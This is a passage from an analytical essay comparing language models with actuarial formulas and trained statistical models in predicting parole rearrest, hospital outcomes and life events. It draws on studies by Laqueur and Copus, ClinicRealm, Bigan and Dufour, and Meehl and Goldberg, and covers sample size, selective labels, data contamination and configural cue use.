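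Laqueur and Copus report an AUC of 0.79 for predicting any arrest within three years. The average squared error was 0.168, compared with 0.216 when everyone is given the same average forecast. The LASSO alone, which is a weighted sum, had an error of 0.171, so adding the trees improved the forecasts very little.

An AUC of 0.79 is high for the field. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, cite one review of pretrial risk tools with AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73, and another of sentencing tools with AUCs from 0.57 to 0.75 in studies of more than 500 people. RAND's *A Better Way to Use Criminal Records in Hiring* (2026) describes a model built on the records of nearly 9.5 million people with convictions. The number of convictions, the time since the last one and the person's age accounted for nearly all of its predictive power. The model's AUC for a new conviction in the coming year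 was 0.70 one year after the last offence and 0.64 after five years.

A formula's AUC also depends on which people it ranks. When Laqueur and Copus applied the New York formula to men the board had refused parole and who left prison when their sentences expired, its AUC fell to 0.72. Even if the 2026 baseline is the same formula, its AUC on the 113 hearings could have been well below 0.79.

In the New York data, judging risk by how disturbing a hearing is can also mislead. Within three years of release, only about 1 percent of the men who had served time for second-degree murder were arrested for a violent felony, compared with almost 12 percent of those who had served time for third-degree burglary. Men who had served longer were arrested less often. Of those who had spent 250 to 500 days in prison, 48 percent were arrested again for any offense within three years, compared with 9 percent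 of those who had spent 7,000 to 10,000 days there. Language models have learned from many stories about murderers, few of them about a 60-year-old who goes home and causes no trouble. If the 113 hearings included such men, a model would have needed to give less weight to the horror of the crime to rank them accurately.

### Better information or better judgment

GPT-5 had the hearing transcripts while the baseline had the variables, so GPT-5 could have won because it had better information, combined information better, or both. In the studies that Grove and Meehl reviewed, any extra facts were available to the clinicians, so they could not explain a win for the formula. Here GPT-5 had the extra facts, and they could explain its entire advantage.

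Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write a risk tool's forecast as f(*X*), where *X* is a person's recorded characteristics. They write a judge's forecast as g(*X*, *U*, *ε*), where *U* is informative facts outside the records, such as remorse, and *ε* is cues that carry little or no information, such as demeanour or the judge's own fatigue. A transcript gives a language model some of *U*, some of *ε*, and whatever part of *X* comes up at the hearing. GPT-5 therefore differed from the baseline in both its inputs and the function it applied to them.

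A hearing can supply a lot of *U*. *A Computational Analysis of California Parole Suitability Hearings*, by Laqueur and Venancio, describes hearings that typically last two to three hours, in which the board tries to understand how the prisoner has changed since the crime. Stanford HAI, a research institute, puts the average parole transcript at 10,000 words. Commissioners also have a file on the prisoner, which in California includes a psychological risk score, his prison record and letters of support.

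New York's commissioners have to consider a man's score on COMPAS, a commercial actuarial tool. A Vera Institute of Justice review could tell from 168 New York hearing transcripts that most of the men had low scores. If a commissioner reads the score aloud, a language model can do well by repeating it, and the test then compares one actuarial tool with another. Researchers could check for this by deleting every mention of a score from the transcripts and running the models again.

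A study would have to test each method on the variables alone, the transcripts alone and both together to separate the effect of the information from the effect of how the method combines it. The AUCs below are invented. The two bold figures in each case are for the pairings of method and information that the 2026 study compared.

| | Variables | Transcripts | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Case 1: language model** | 0.66 | **0.74** | 0.75 |
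| **Case 1: trained statistical model** | **0.70** | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| **Case 2: language model** | 0.74 | **0.74** | 0.76 |
| **Case 2: trained statistical model** | **0.70** | 0.69 | 0.71 |

In both cases the language model scores 0.74 and the baseline 0.70. In Case 1 the statistical model is better in every column, and the language model beats the baseline only because it has the transcripts. An agency in that position should find a way to include the transcripts in its formula. In Case 2 the transcripts hardly matter, and the language model makes better use of the same facts.

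The easiest missing cell to fill is the language model on variables alone, because a program can turn 91 columns into a page of text. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) provides some evidence from another setting. It used a language model to score defendants from ordinary recorded variables, because the model's general knowledge of reoffending might add something. The scores explained nothing about recidivism that the variables and a random forest didn't already explain. This fits Case 1 better than Case 2, but it concerns different people, and a model whose scores add nothing to a formula might still, on its own, be as accurate as the formula.

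Training a statistical model on transcripts would take more work. Someone has to convert the text into numbers, as Büschken, Donnelly and Allenby did with GPT-4.1 to analyse parole decisions statistically. Training also needs far more than 113 hearings with known outcomes. Enough transcripts are available, since Laqueur and Venancio processed more than 8,000 from California by machine.

### How much 113 hearings can settle

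Suppose that a quarter of the men were rearrested and that a forecaster's true AUC is 0.70, both ordinary numbers for this field. There are then 28 rearrested men and 85 others, and the AUC is calculated from the 2,380 pairs that match one man from each group. Each rearrested man appears in 85 of those pairs, so moving just one of them from the top of the ranking to the bottom lowers the AUC by 0.036.

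A standard approximation for the standard error (SE), the typical size of the chance error in an AUC of *A*, is

SE² = [*A*(1 − *A*) + (*n*₁ − 1)(*Q*₁ − *A*²) + (*n*₀ − 1)(*Q*₂ − *A*²)] / (*n*₁*n*₀)

where *n*₁ is the number of rearrested men and *n*₀ the number of others. *Q*₁, estimated as *A*/(2 − *A*), is the chance that two rearrested men both rank above one of the others. *Q*₂, estimated as 2*A*²/(1 + *A*), is the chance that one rearrested man ranks above two of the others. With 28 and 85 men and an AUC of 0.70, the top line comes to 8.78. Dividing by 2,380 and taking the square root gives a standard error of about 0.06, so a 95 percent interval runs from roughly 0.58 to 0.82. The low end is barely better than guessing and the high end would be an exceptional risk tool. A rearrest rate of 31 percent, the three-year figure for New York, improves the standard error only to 0.056. For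 the 4,168 men in the earlier study the same formula gives less than 0.01.

The comparison between GPT-5 and the baseline is somewhat more precise than this suggests, because both make forecasts for the same men. Several arrests that nobody could have foreseen, for example, would lower both scores. The standard error of the difference is about 0.06 × √(2(1 − *r*)), where *r* is the correlation between the two chance errors. For a 95 percent interval to exclude a tie, GPT-5 would have to lead by about 0.12 if *r* is 0.5, or about 0.075 if *r* is 0.8. Either would be a big lead in a field where most tools score between 0.6 and 0.75. Researchers would need about 1,300 hearings to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a true lead of 0.05 with *r* at 0.5.

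Testing seven models makes it more likely that one beats the baseline by luck. If the seven models and the baseline were equally good and chance alone decided their order, at least one model would beat the baseline seven times in eight. The best model would also look better than it was. If each model had a true AUC of 0.70, with correlations of 0.5, the best measured AUC would average about 0.76. This matters less if Laqueur and Copus expected GPT-5 to be the strongest before they saw the arrests. Testing only GPT-5 on a new set of hearings would remove the problem.

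Anyone running such a repeat would also have to establish which GPT-5 model they were using, because the system combines two models and chooses between them depending on the prompt, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #61*. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 (Artificial Lawyer, *GPT-5 Tops Harvey’s BigLaw Bench Eval*, 2025), and newer models may well do better on the same transcripts.

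### The men who stayed in prison

Researchers can see whether a man is rearrested only if he has left prison. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because the decision under study also determines whose outcomes researchers can see. Forecasts can be excellent for the released men but badly wrong for the others.

In a hypothetical group of 100 men with identical records, 60 describe a realistic plan at their hearings and 40 talk about getting revenge. The board releases the first 60, and 12 of them (20 percent) are rearrested. Of the 40 who stay in prison, 20 would have been rearrested if released. A formula that learns from the released men forecasts 20 percent for everyone with this record, although the rate would be 32 percent if all 100 were released. A language model that reads the hearings and forecasts 20 percent for the first group and 50 percent for the second is right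 about both. But an evaluation can include only the released men, for whom the model and the formula give the same forecast, so it doesn't show the model's advantage.

The bias could also favour the language model. If a board chose whom to release entirely by the record, the released men would have similar records but very different hearings. Because their records would vary so little, the formula would appear less accurate than it is.

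Laqueur and Copus (2022) found that New York's board did not select strongly on recorded risk, since the men it released and the men it refused had similar predicted risks. They also tested for hidden facts that the board knew but the formula left out. One test used 3,642 men whom the board had refused and then heard again. A second formula, which predicted the board's decisions, had given these men an average 20 percent chance of release at the first hearing. The board released 24 percent of them at the second, so hidden facts had probably not made release hopeless for most of them.

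Laqueur and Copus ran a more direct test on 6,784 men who were refused parole and served out their sentences. The forecasts for any arrest were well calibrated, but 11.7 percent of the men were arrested for a violent felony within three years, compared with a forecast of 9 percent. The last test used 2017, when the board's release rate rose from around 20 percent to 31 percent. The formula predicted that 15 percent of that year's parolees would be rearrested within a year, and 17.6 percent were. If the additional men released account for the whole difference, their rearrest rate was about 50 percent higher than predicted. Laqueur and Copus judged the bias manageable and repeated their main estimates assuming that refused men were up to twice as risky as the formula indicated.

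This is fairly reassuring about the formula, but less so about GPT-5, because a transcript contains much of what the board reacted to. The test on men who served out their sentences would suit a language model well. Researchers could give it transcripts of the hearings at which the board refused these men parole, then look up their arrests after release.

### Justifications that do not explain the forecast

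Laqueur and Copus start from four limits of actuarial methods. These methods generally need structured data, cannot use rare details of a case, are less accurate where outcome data are scarce or incomplete, and give no justification for an individual forecast. GPT-5's result bears most clearly on the first limit, because the model read hearings as they stood and performed at least respectably. The result also offers some hope for a small state with too few releases to fit a formula, though the state would still need outcome data to check whether the model worked there.

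A higher overall score is little evidence that a model handles rare details well. Among 113 men, a broken-leg exception might occur once or not at all, and a model could miss it and still have the highest score. To show that GPT-5 can recognise exceptions, someone would have to score its judgments in the cases where it departs most from the baseline, as Meehl proposed for clinicians.

Language models seemed to have their clearest advantage over a points table in justifying their forecasts, and the finding undercuts that advantage. A justification can cite a fact that made no difference to the number, or leave out one that did. It can also be so general that the same paragraph about a certificate, a sister and a fight would fit a forecast of 20 percent as well as one of 45. The abstract does not specify which kind of failure the test found. Human experts might fail the test too, and a fair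 comparison would apply it to their reasons as well.

None of this affects GPT-5's accuracy, so a researcher who only wants the men ranked can ignore the paragraphs, but a parole board can't. Since 2016, New York has required a written explanation when the board refuses parole contrary to the COMPAS score. If a board copied its explanation from a model, and that explanation gave the lack of a place to live as the reason, the prisoner could spend two years arranging a room with his sister, come back, and get the same forecast with a different reason.

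## Language models against statistical models on the same records

GPT-5 had hearing transcripts that the parole formula lacked, so that study could not separate better information from better judgment. Comparisons that give a language model and a trained formula the same recorded facts come closer to Meehl's question. Much of this research uses hospital records, which are plentiful and include outcomes known within days or weeks. The results seem to conflict. The formula is far more accurate in some studies, but a language model with no training on the task is more accurate in others.

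### Seven facts about a defendant

In one of the earlier comparisons, *Generative Models, Humans, Predictive Models*, Mallari, Adebayo and colleagues (2024) studied predictions of rearrest for 1,000 defendants from Broward County, Florida, whose later arrests are on record. Another team had already asked 20 online workers per defendant whether the person would commit another crime within two years. The workers saw a short description giving the defendant's sex, age, charge and its seriousness, earlier convictions, and juvenile felonies and misdemeanours. Mallari and colleagues put the same question to OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3.2 90B and the smaller Mistral NeMo. They compared the models' answers with the workers' majority vote and with COMPAS, counting a COMPAS score of 5 or more out of 10 as a yes.

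The language models were no more accurate than the workers, and on average their accuracy was within two percentage points of COMPAS's. The best model nearly matched COMPAS, but only when the prompt included the defendant's race. All three models predicted a new arrest for too many defendants. The actual share was 47.6 percent, and the workers and COMPAS predicted about that share.

The models' answers were easy to shift. Adding the COMPAS score or the workers' verdict to the prompt raised accuracy, in some cases above the workers' own. Telling the models to ignore race because discrimination is illegal could sharply reduce the number of yes answers. Attaching a photograph of an unrelated person made the models more accurate, which Mallari and colleagues attribute to the mere presence of an image. The prompts with photos also included a line telling the model that it was a judge, which may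 have contributed.

Nearly matching COMPAS is a modest achievement here, since untrained workers did at least as well. The study included no formula fitted to Broward County's own arrests, though one would probably have been harder to match.

### Thousands of labelled patients

*Large language models are less effective at clinical prediction tasks* (Brown, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with a gradient-boosted model, a statistical model that learns from labelled cases, meaning records with known outcomes. One task was to predict whether a patient at Vanderbilt University Medical Center would go home within 24 hours. The other was to predict whether an emergency patient at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston would need intensive care within 24 hours. The researchers tested the gradient-boosted model by ten-fold cross-validation on 28,880 Vanderbilt records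 and 393,576 Boston records. If they used the full datasets, the model learned from about 26,000 Vanderbilt cases or 354,000 Boston cases in each round. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 received 1,500 records from each hospital as lists of named values.

The trained model had an AUC of 0.85 at Vanderbilt and 0.89 in Boston. GPT-4 had AUCs of 0.63 and 0.60, and GPT-3.5 was close to chance, with 0.54 and 0.52. Brown and colleagues also tried adding five patients with known outcomes to the prompt, chosen where possible for their similarity to the new patient. This raised GPT-4's AUCs only to 0.64 and 0.61.

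The Vanderbilt task favoured the trained model somewhat. Fifteen of the variables came from the audit log, the automatic record of who opened or changed a patient's chart. Brown and colleagues had picked those 15 because they mattered most to an earlier gradient-boosted model, and ordinary text probably contains little about what such entries imply for a discharge. But the gap was even wider in Boston, where the variables were familiar ones such as age, vital signs and recent hospital stays.

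Markus and Seinen, in *Prognostic Risk Prediction using Large Language Models*, ran a simpler comparison on Dutch general practice records. They described each patient by age, sex and the presence or absence of 47 items, mostly diagnoses and prescriptions. They fitted a LASSO to three quarters of the patients and gave Qwen3-30B, a fairly small model from Alibaba, the same facts about the remaining quarter as a plain list. For predicting dementia within five years among 30,985 people aged 55 to 85, the LASSO had an AUC of 0.84 and the language model 0.74. For predicting heart failure or stroke among 9,109 people with newly diagnosed type 2 diabetes, the AUCs were 0.78 and 0.68.

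Both methods had the same facts about each patient, so extra information can't explain the ten-point gap. Unlike the language model, the LASSO had learned from past outcomes how much weight to give each fact. The better method was again a weighted sum, the kind of rule that did best against clinicians in Grove's meta-analysis.

*ClinicRealm* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) included some stronger language models than those in these two studies. It tested 15 GPT-style language models, 11 conventional statistical models and five older text models, mostly on records from the same Boston hospital. The newer language models still predicted much less accurately than neural networks trained on thousands of labelled cases in a table. AdaCare, a neural network designed for hospital records, learned from the structured data of 8,750 patients. It separated patients who died in hospital from those who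 survived with an AUC of 0.94, compared with 0.81 for GPT-5. For readmission within 30 days, the best trained network had an AUC of 0.83 and GPT-5 had 0.66.

### Ten labelled patients

To imitate a hospital with few past cases of a rare disease, Zhu and colleagues also trained the conventional models on just ten patients, five with the outcome and five without (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2024, preprint). AdaCare's AUC for hospital deaths fell from 0.94 to 0.80, below GPT-4o's 0.86.

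That lead is fragile. GPT-4o's AUC was only 0.76 before Zhu and colleagues added in-context learning, which usually means worked examples, to its prompt. The prompt therefore determined which method scored higher. The test set also had only 17 deaths among 200 patients. The approximation used for the parole hearings gives each AUC a standard error of about 0.06, as large as the lead.

*Performance of Large Language Models vs Conventional Machine Learning* (Bigan and Dufour, 2026) tested small samples more thoroughly, though both authors work for TinyPred, a company that may have a commercial interest in the result. They used three prediction tasks: death within 30 days from sepsis, the spread of stomach cancer to the lymph nodes, and which of two types of acute leukaemia a patient had. For each task they drew training groups of 10, 20 or 50 patients and tested on 400 others, repeating this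 with nine different training groups. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B received the training patients and their outcomes in the prompt. The conventional methods included logistic regression, random forests, boosted trees and two recent neural networks for tabular data.

With ten training patients, both language models had a higher average AUC than every conventional method on all three tasks, with values from 0.78 to 0.94. The conventional methods needed about 50 patients to do as well. The language models' results also depended much less on which patients were in the training group.

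A formula fitted to only ten patients can be misleading. In one of the sepsis groups, only one of the ten died, a woman of 38 with signs of severe kidney trouble, while patients aged 78, 84 and 88 survived. A formula based only on this group would tend to associate youth with a higher risk of death. A language model's training text includes medical literature reporting that old age raises the risk of dying from sepsis, so the model doesn't have to learn the effect of age from these ten people.

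Bigan and Dufour tested this explanation by removing the meaning from the prompt. They replaced the variable names with codes such as C0 and C1, rescaled the numbers, and called the outcomes 0 and 1. This left the statistical patterns in the ten cases unchanged, but the language models' accuracy fell to the level of the conventional methods. Giving each variable its neighbour's name also lowered the AUC for sepsis and leukaemia. It made little difference for stomach cancer, where values such as "T2" reveal a tumour's stage whatever the column is called. The advantage therefore came from medical information already in the models.

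The number of cases a statistical model needs to predict well depends on how strong the cues are. ClinicRealm also tested a dataset of Covid patients, where a boosted-tree model needed only ten cases to predict deaths with an AUC of 0.99, so no language model could do much better.

### Notes instead of tables

Researchers have usually used a BERT-style model to get hospital notes into a formula. This is a smaller and older kind of language model that converts text into numbers, and researchers train it to predict risk using patients whose outcomes are known. ClinicRealm tested five of these models, and the strongest was GatorTron, which was trained on 8,750 patients.

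GatorTron predicted hospital deaths from notes written in the first 24 hours with an AUC of 0.88. Without training on the task, GPT-5 reached 0.90 and DeepSeek-R1 reached 0.91. Only 20 of the 200 test patients died, so DeepSeek-R1's lead of 0.03 could easily be chance. Even a tie would be useful to a hospital, because it could skip collecting thousands of labelled cases to train a model.

The lead was larger for predicting readmission from discharge summaries. OpenAI's o3-mini-high had an AUC of 0.88 and GPT-5 had 0.86, against 0.76 for GatorTron, and a gap that size is unlikely to be due to chance. But GatorTron was at a disadvantage because, according to Zhu and colleagues' preprint, it takes in only 512 tokens (about 400 words) at a time, while GPT-5 can read a whole summary.

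The highest scores in the study, around 0.98 for identifying deaths from discharge summaries, are the least informative because doctors write these summaries after the outcome is known. Zhu and colleagues deleted words such as "deceased", but the summary of a fatal stay may still differ in other ways, such as listing no follow-up appointment. They accept that this task is closer to classifying documents than to prediction.

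For readmission, ClinicRealm fills in all six cells of the grid that the parole study left mostly empty:

| | Structured record | Discharge summary | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5, no training on the task** | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| **Trained models** | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.82 |

GPT-5 was much worse than the trained model on the structured record and much better on the summary. Adding the record to the summary made GPT-5's forecasts worse, lowering its AUC from 0.86 to 0.74. Zhu and colleagues suspect that the weaker information in the record obscured the stronger information in the summary.

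### Sorting the results

Most of the apparent contradiction disappears when the results are sorted by the kind of input and the number of labelled cases.

| Task and study | Input | Labelled cases | Trained model's AUC | Language model's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care, Brown and colleagues | Table | about 354,000 | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| Discharge, Brown and colleagues | Table | about 26,000 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
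| Dementia, Markus and Seinen | Table | about 23,000 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Hospital death, Zhu and colleagues | Table | 8,750 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| Heart failure or stroke, Markus and Seinen | Table | about 6,800 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Hospital death, Zhu and colleagues | Table | 10 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Three tasks, Bigan and Dufour | Table | 10 | Lower on each task | 0.78 to 0.94 |
| Hospital death, Zhu and colleagues | Notes | 8,750 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
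| Readmission, Zhu and colleagues | Notes | 8,750 | 0.76 | 0.88 |

The trained model outperforms the language model every time there are thousands of labelled cases in a table. The language model does better when the trained model has only ten cases, or when both work from notes. GPT-5 outperformed a parole formula with 4,000 labelled cases, which fits this pattern if its advantage came from the hearing transcripts.

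The size of the gaps is harder to explain. GPT-4 in Brown's study was an older model than GPT-4o, but the two also had different tasks, so we can't tell how much of the difference between 0.60 and 0.86 is due to progress. Worked examples barely helped GPT-4 in Brown's study, but GPT-4o gained ten points from them in ClinicRealm. Grundmann, Frick and colleagues (2026) report in *CliniBench* that models predicting discharge diagnoses from admission notes improved notably when the prompt included similar patients.

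### Answers the model may have seen

A language model can also score well on a public dataset because the answers were in its training text. The Broward County data are an obvious candidate for this, since journalists collected them and researchers have used them widely.

Suppose a language model can correctly predict the outcomes of 65 of 100 defendants from the facts alone, but has memorised the outcomes of 20 of them. It gets those 20 right and 65 percent of the other 80, for a total of 72. It would lose the extra seven points on new defendants. Cross-validation does not fix this, because it keeps the test cases out of the data used to fit the statistical formula but cannot remove them from the text the language model was trained on.

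Information about the test cases can also reach a model indirectly, through published analyses of the dataset that report which variables predicted the outcome and how strongly. A model trained on those papers starts with conclusions drawn from the test cases, even if its training data included none of the rows.

Bigan and Dufour avoided the problem by choosing datasets published between January 2024 and March 2025, after the training text of their two language models ended in October and December 2023. This also makes their experiment with coded variable names more convincing. With an older dataset, accuracy could drop after the names were removed because the model could no longer recall rows it had memorised, but these models had no memorised rows to recall. Other researchers have tested models directly for memorised rows.

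ClinicRealm's evidence is weaker on this point. Zhu and colleagues compare the dates of the models and the datasets, but they can't inspect a commercial model's training text to check for the records. They obtained the Boston records under a data use agreement, which makes copies on the web less likely. Several of the older text models, including GatorTron, had definitely trained on notes from the Boston hospital, and the newer models still did at least as well.

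### A language model trained on recorded lives

The language models discussed so far were mechanical but not actuarial, because nobody had fitted them to outcomes. In *LifeSentence*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) fitted one to data from the German Socio-Economic Panel, a long-running household survey. They wrote out the lives of 65,606 people as dated lists of events, such as finishing school, starting work as a nurse, marrying, receiving a diagnosis and dying. They fine-tuned Mistral Small 3.1, a model with 24 billion weights, on 80 percent of these lives and tested it on the other 13,121. The fine-tuning left the original weights unchanged and trained a small number of additional ones.

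LifeSentence meets the four criteria about as well as a language model can. Its weights are fixed, it runs at temperature zero, part of its rule comes from outcomes, and Liu and colleagues tested it on new people. It is therefore actuarial, though much of what it contains still comes from ordinary text. For example, its forecasts reproduce the income gap between men and women, and Liu and colleagues say they can't tell how much of the gap comes from the survey and how much from stereotypes in the earlier training.

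In the main test, each method received a life history up to some point and had to predict the next event and the person's age when it happened. LifeSentence predicted the right type of event 61.6 percent of the time, compared with 58.2 percent for the best conventional model, which used gradient boosting. LifeSentence got both the type of event and the exact age right 35.3 percent of the time, compared with 15.0 percent for the gradient-boosted model. That is closer to a 2.4-fold improvement than the threefold one Liu and colleagues describe.

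The scoring of ages probably exaggerates the gap. The conventional models estimated age by regression, which predicts an average. If half of a group of similar people marry at 26 and half at 30, a regression predicts 28 and is never exactly right, while a language model that picks one of the two ages is right half the time. The 3.4-point lead on the type of event is a better guide to what the language model added. Even that lead may come partly from better information, because LifeSentence received the names of occupations and diagnoses and the other models did not.

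### How much there is to predict

A small lead may be all that any method can achieve if the facts on file reveal little about the future. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) measured how well such facts predict 484 outcomes. They used a survey of children born in large American cities between 1998 and 2000. From more than 15,000 variables recorded between birth and age nine, they predicted outcomes for the child and family at age 15, including school suspensions, health and household income. They trained up to 15,160 conventional models for each outcome, and no language models.

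Their measure was R², which compares the forecasts with giving everyone the average:

R² = 1 − (squared error of the forecasts) / (squared error of the average)

A perfect forecast has an R² of 1, and one no better than predicting the average for everyone has an R² of 0. The median across the 484 survey outcomes was 0.03, and for 31 percent of them the selected model was no better than the average. If an outcome affects 30 percent of people, a forecaster could score 0.03 by splitting everyone into two equal groups, one where 22 percent turn out to have it and one where 38 percent do. The New York parole formula did much better. Its error was 0.168, against 0.216 for predicting the average, which gives an R² of 0.22.

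Elaborate models predicted only slightly better than a regression on the single most useful variable, with a median difference of 0.01 in R². Even among the most predictable tenth of outcomes, the difference was 0.06. The gap was larger for height at 15, where the best model had an R² of 0.62 and a regression on the child's sex alone had 0.33. But when Cantrell and colleagues added the child's height at nine relative to others of that age, the regression also reached 0.62.

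A better way of combining the same facts can only bring forecasts closer to the true rate among people with the same record, which limits how much it can improve accuracy. If 30 percent of those people have the outcome, even a forecast of exactly 30 percent for each of them has an average squared error of 0.21, whether it comes from a clerk, a psychologist or a language model. Reducing that error requires new facts that divide them into groups with higher and lower rates. Some relevant facts, such as a parent losing a job three years later, don't exist yet when the forecast is made.

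Hospital patients are easier to predict partly because the outcome comes so soon. A blood test on the day of admission is a better guide to whether someone will survive the month than an interview with a nine-year-old's mother is to the child's school years. Predictions from the survey could still improve, however. Cantrell and colleagues had only 2,121 families to learn from, which may account for part of the error, and they did not test the newest methods.

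More informative questions could help too. Cantrell and colleagues cite research on births and adoptions in which a small survey gave better predictions than a much larger official register, largely because the survey asked people about their plans to have children. Parole hearings and doctors' notes can also include people's plans, which a table leaves out unless it has a column for them.

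## Whether models use combinations of cues that additive formulas miss

A points table gives a prisoner the same credit for having a place to live, whatever else is in his file. Clinicians have long objected that the meaning of one fact about a person can depend on the others. A room at his sister's house may help one man stay out of trouble but endanger another, whose old accomplices live on her street. They argue that an expert sees such patterns, while a formula that weighs each cue separately misses them. Psychologists call this supposed skill of interpreting cues in combination configural cue use. A language model could plausibly have it too, since it takes in the whole file and its network isn't limited to adding up separate cues.

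### Two useless questions that separate perfectly

Meehl took the clinicians' claim seriously. In 1945 he critiqued how a leading theory of behaviour handled "stimulus patterning", and his 1950 article "Configural Scoring" is the source of the best-known example (both are listed in the University of Minnesota's *All Publications of Paul E. Meehl*). In that example, 100 psychiatric patients and 100 other people answer two true-or-false questions.

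| Answers | Patients | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Both true | 50 | 0 |
| Both false | 50 | 0 |
| Only the first true | 0 | 50 |
| Only the second true | 0 | 50 |

Half the patients and half the others answer "true" to each question, so neither question alone helps tell the two groups apart. Both answers together are enough to sort all 200 people correctly, because patients give the same answer to both questions and the others don't.

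Adding up the answers doesn't reveal this. If each "true" gets one point, patients score 0 or 2 and everyone else scores 1. The AUC is 0.5 whatever weights the two questions get. A cutoff that counts only people with two points as patients would classify 150 of the 200 people correctly, but would miss half the patients.

A formula can express the pattern if it includes the product of the two answers. With "true" as 1 and "false" as 0, the sum 1 − *x*₁ − *x*₂ + 2*x*₁*x*₂ equals 1 for every patient and 0 for everyone else. But knowing which products to include is difficult. The 91 variables in the New York parole formula form 4,095 pairs, almost as many as the 4,168 men in the data. A clinician who knew from experience which pairs matter would have an advantage.

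### Goldberg's 29 clinicians

The Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI) is a long true-or-false questionnaire that produces scores on scales such as depression and paranoia. Clinicians read the scores together as a profile, and the common belief was that the profiles of psychotic and neurotic patients differed in "highly configural" ways. Meehl thought this made the profiles a good test. He had 29 clinical psychologists rate 861 profiles of 11 scales each, from least to most psychotic. The patients came from seven hospitals and clinics that had diagnosed each one as psychotic or neurotic.

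Lewis Goldberg, a psychologist at the Oregon Research Institute, studied these data for years. *Nonlinear Models in Decision Making* (Ganzach, 1998) recounts his 1965 finding that a sum of five scales, L + Pa + Sc − Hy − Pt, predicted the diagnosis better than any of the usual nonlinear rules. The formula adds the scores for defensiveness, paranoia and schizophrenia and subtracts those for hysteria and obsessive anxiety. Goldberg later tested whether 65 of the clinicians' nonlinear rules could explain anything that an additive formula had missed. Only one showed a statistically significant relationship, fewer than the roughly three expected by chance.

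Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, fitted a separate weighted sum of the 11 scales to each psychologist's ratings, without using the diagnoses. Each formula is a "model of the judge" because it imitates one person. The psychologists believed that the profiles had to be read as patterns, but the formulas' outputs correlated with their ratings at .77 on average, which means that a weighted sum reproduced roughly 60 percent of the variance in the ratings.

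Goldberg then compared each formula with the psychologist it imitated. For 25 of the 29 psychologists, the formula's output correlated more highly with the diagnoses than the psychologist's own judgments did. The average correlation was .31 for the formulas and .28 for the psychologists. When he fitted each formula to only a tenth of the profiles and tested it on the rest, the formula still did better than its psychologist in 21 of the 29 cases. The advantage is small but odd, because each formula was fitted only to the psychologist's judgments.

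An equation from earlier work on judgment, the lens model equation, accounts for the result:

*r*ₐ = *G* × *R*ₑ × *R*ₛ + *C* × √(1 − *R*ₑ²) × √(1 − *R*ₛ²)

- *r*ₐ is the correlation between the judge's ratings and the outcome.
- *R*ₑ is how well the best additive formula predicts the outcome.
- *R*ₛ is how well an additive formula predicts the judge.
- *G* is the correlation between the predictions of those two formulas.
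- *C* is the correlation between the two remainders, meaning the part of the outcome and the part of the judge's ratings that the formulas fail to reproduce.

A judge who sees valid patterns that no sum can capture has a *C* above zero.

Goldberg's psychologists averaged .68 for *G*, .46 for *R*ₑ, .77 for *R*ₛ and .08 for *C*. These values make the first half of the equation .24 and the second about .05. Replacing a psychologist with the matching formula removes the psychologist's inconsistency, which raises *R*ₛ to 1 and adds .07. It also loses the .05 that came from seeing patterns, so the formula is slightly more accurate overall.

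Goldberg also averaged the ratings of all 29 psychologists, which cancels out much of their individual inconsistency. *C* rose to .13, and the averaged ratings had a correlation of .35 with the diagnoses, compared with .33 for a formula that imitated them. The psychologists had apparently noticed something real that the additive formula missed, but inconsistency mostly hid it in any one person's ratings.

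Ganzach later identified part of what they had noticed. Suppose one patient scores 60 on two psychotic scales, and another scores 45 on one and 75 on the other. An equally weighted sum gives both patients the same score. The psychologists tended to rate the uneven profile as more psychotic, which was sensible because a single strong symptom was enough for the diagnosis. Ganzach measured the unevenness, or scatter, among the psychotic scales and among the neurotic scales, and added both measures to Goldberg's five-scale formula. On profiles not used to set the weights, the formula's correlation with the diagnosis rose from .44 to .46, and from .41 to .45 when he swapped the fitting and testing sets.

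The psychologists' ratings also reflected the scatter of all the scales taken together, a pattern that added nothing to a sum's prediction of the diagnosis. The clinicians were right that valid patterns existed, but they also used an invalid one, and the valid ones improved a good formula only slightly.

### Why a sum is hard to beat

In Meehl's example, each answer reverses the meaning of the other. Cues about people rarely interact this way. An earlier conviction may raise the risk of reoffending more for a young man than for an old one, but it seldom lowers anyone's risk. Adding up the cues can approximate this kind of relationship well.

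Suppose there are four equally large groups of prisoners. The risk of a violation is 10 percent for men with neither of two cues, 20 percent for men with only one, and 60 percent for men with both. The combination matters, since each cue adds 10 points alone and 40 points when the other is present. The best additive formula forecasts 2.5 percent for men with neither cue, 27.5 percent for men with one, and 52.5 percent for men with both, and still captures 85 percent of the variance in risk among the groups. The best additive formula for Meehl's two questions would capture none of the variance.

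Goldberg describes a 1961 experiment in which Douwe Yntema and Warren Torgerson trained people to judge objects that varied in size, shape and colour, using a deliberately configural rule. One participant's judgments reached a correlation of .84 with the correct answers. An additive formula fitted to those judgments reached .89, even though the true rule was not additive. An additive formula's high accuracy is therefore weak evidence that either the true rule or the judge's reasoning is additive.

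*Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025), which compares language models with human annotators, draws on wider research on human judgment. In that research, configural components, which depend on combinations of cues, typically explain only a small part of the variance in people's judgments, and it is uncertain whether they carry over from one task to another. Combinations also seem to add little when predicting outcomes. In the New York parole study, adding decision trees, which can represent combinations, barely improved on a weighted sum. Even if language models do detect combinations among recorded facts, they may not gain much accuracy from them.

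### Claude on tables with two columns

Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026), in *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, tested whether Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 can pick up patterns from numerical examples. Claude received the labelled examples and the cases to classify in one message. It had no tools, so it could not write and run a program.

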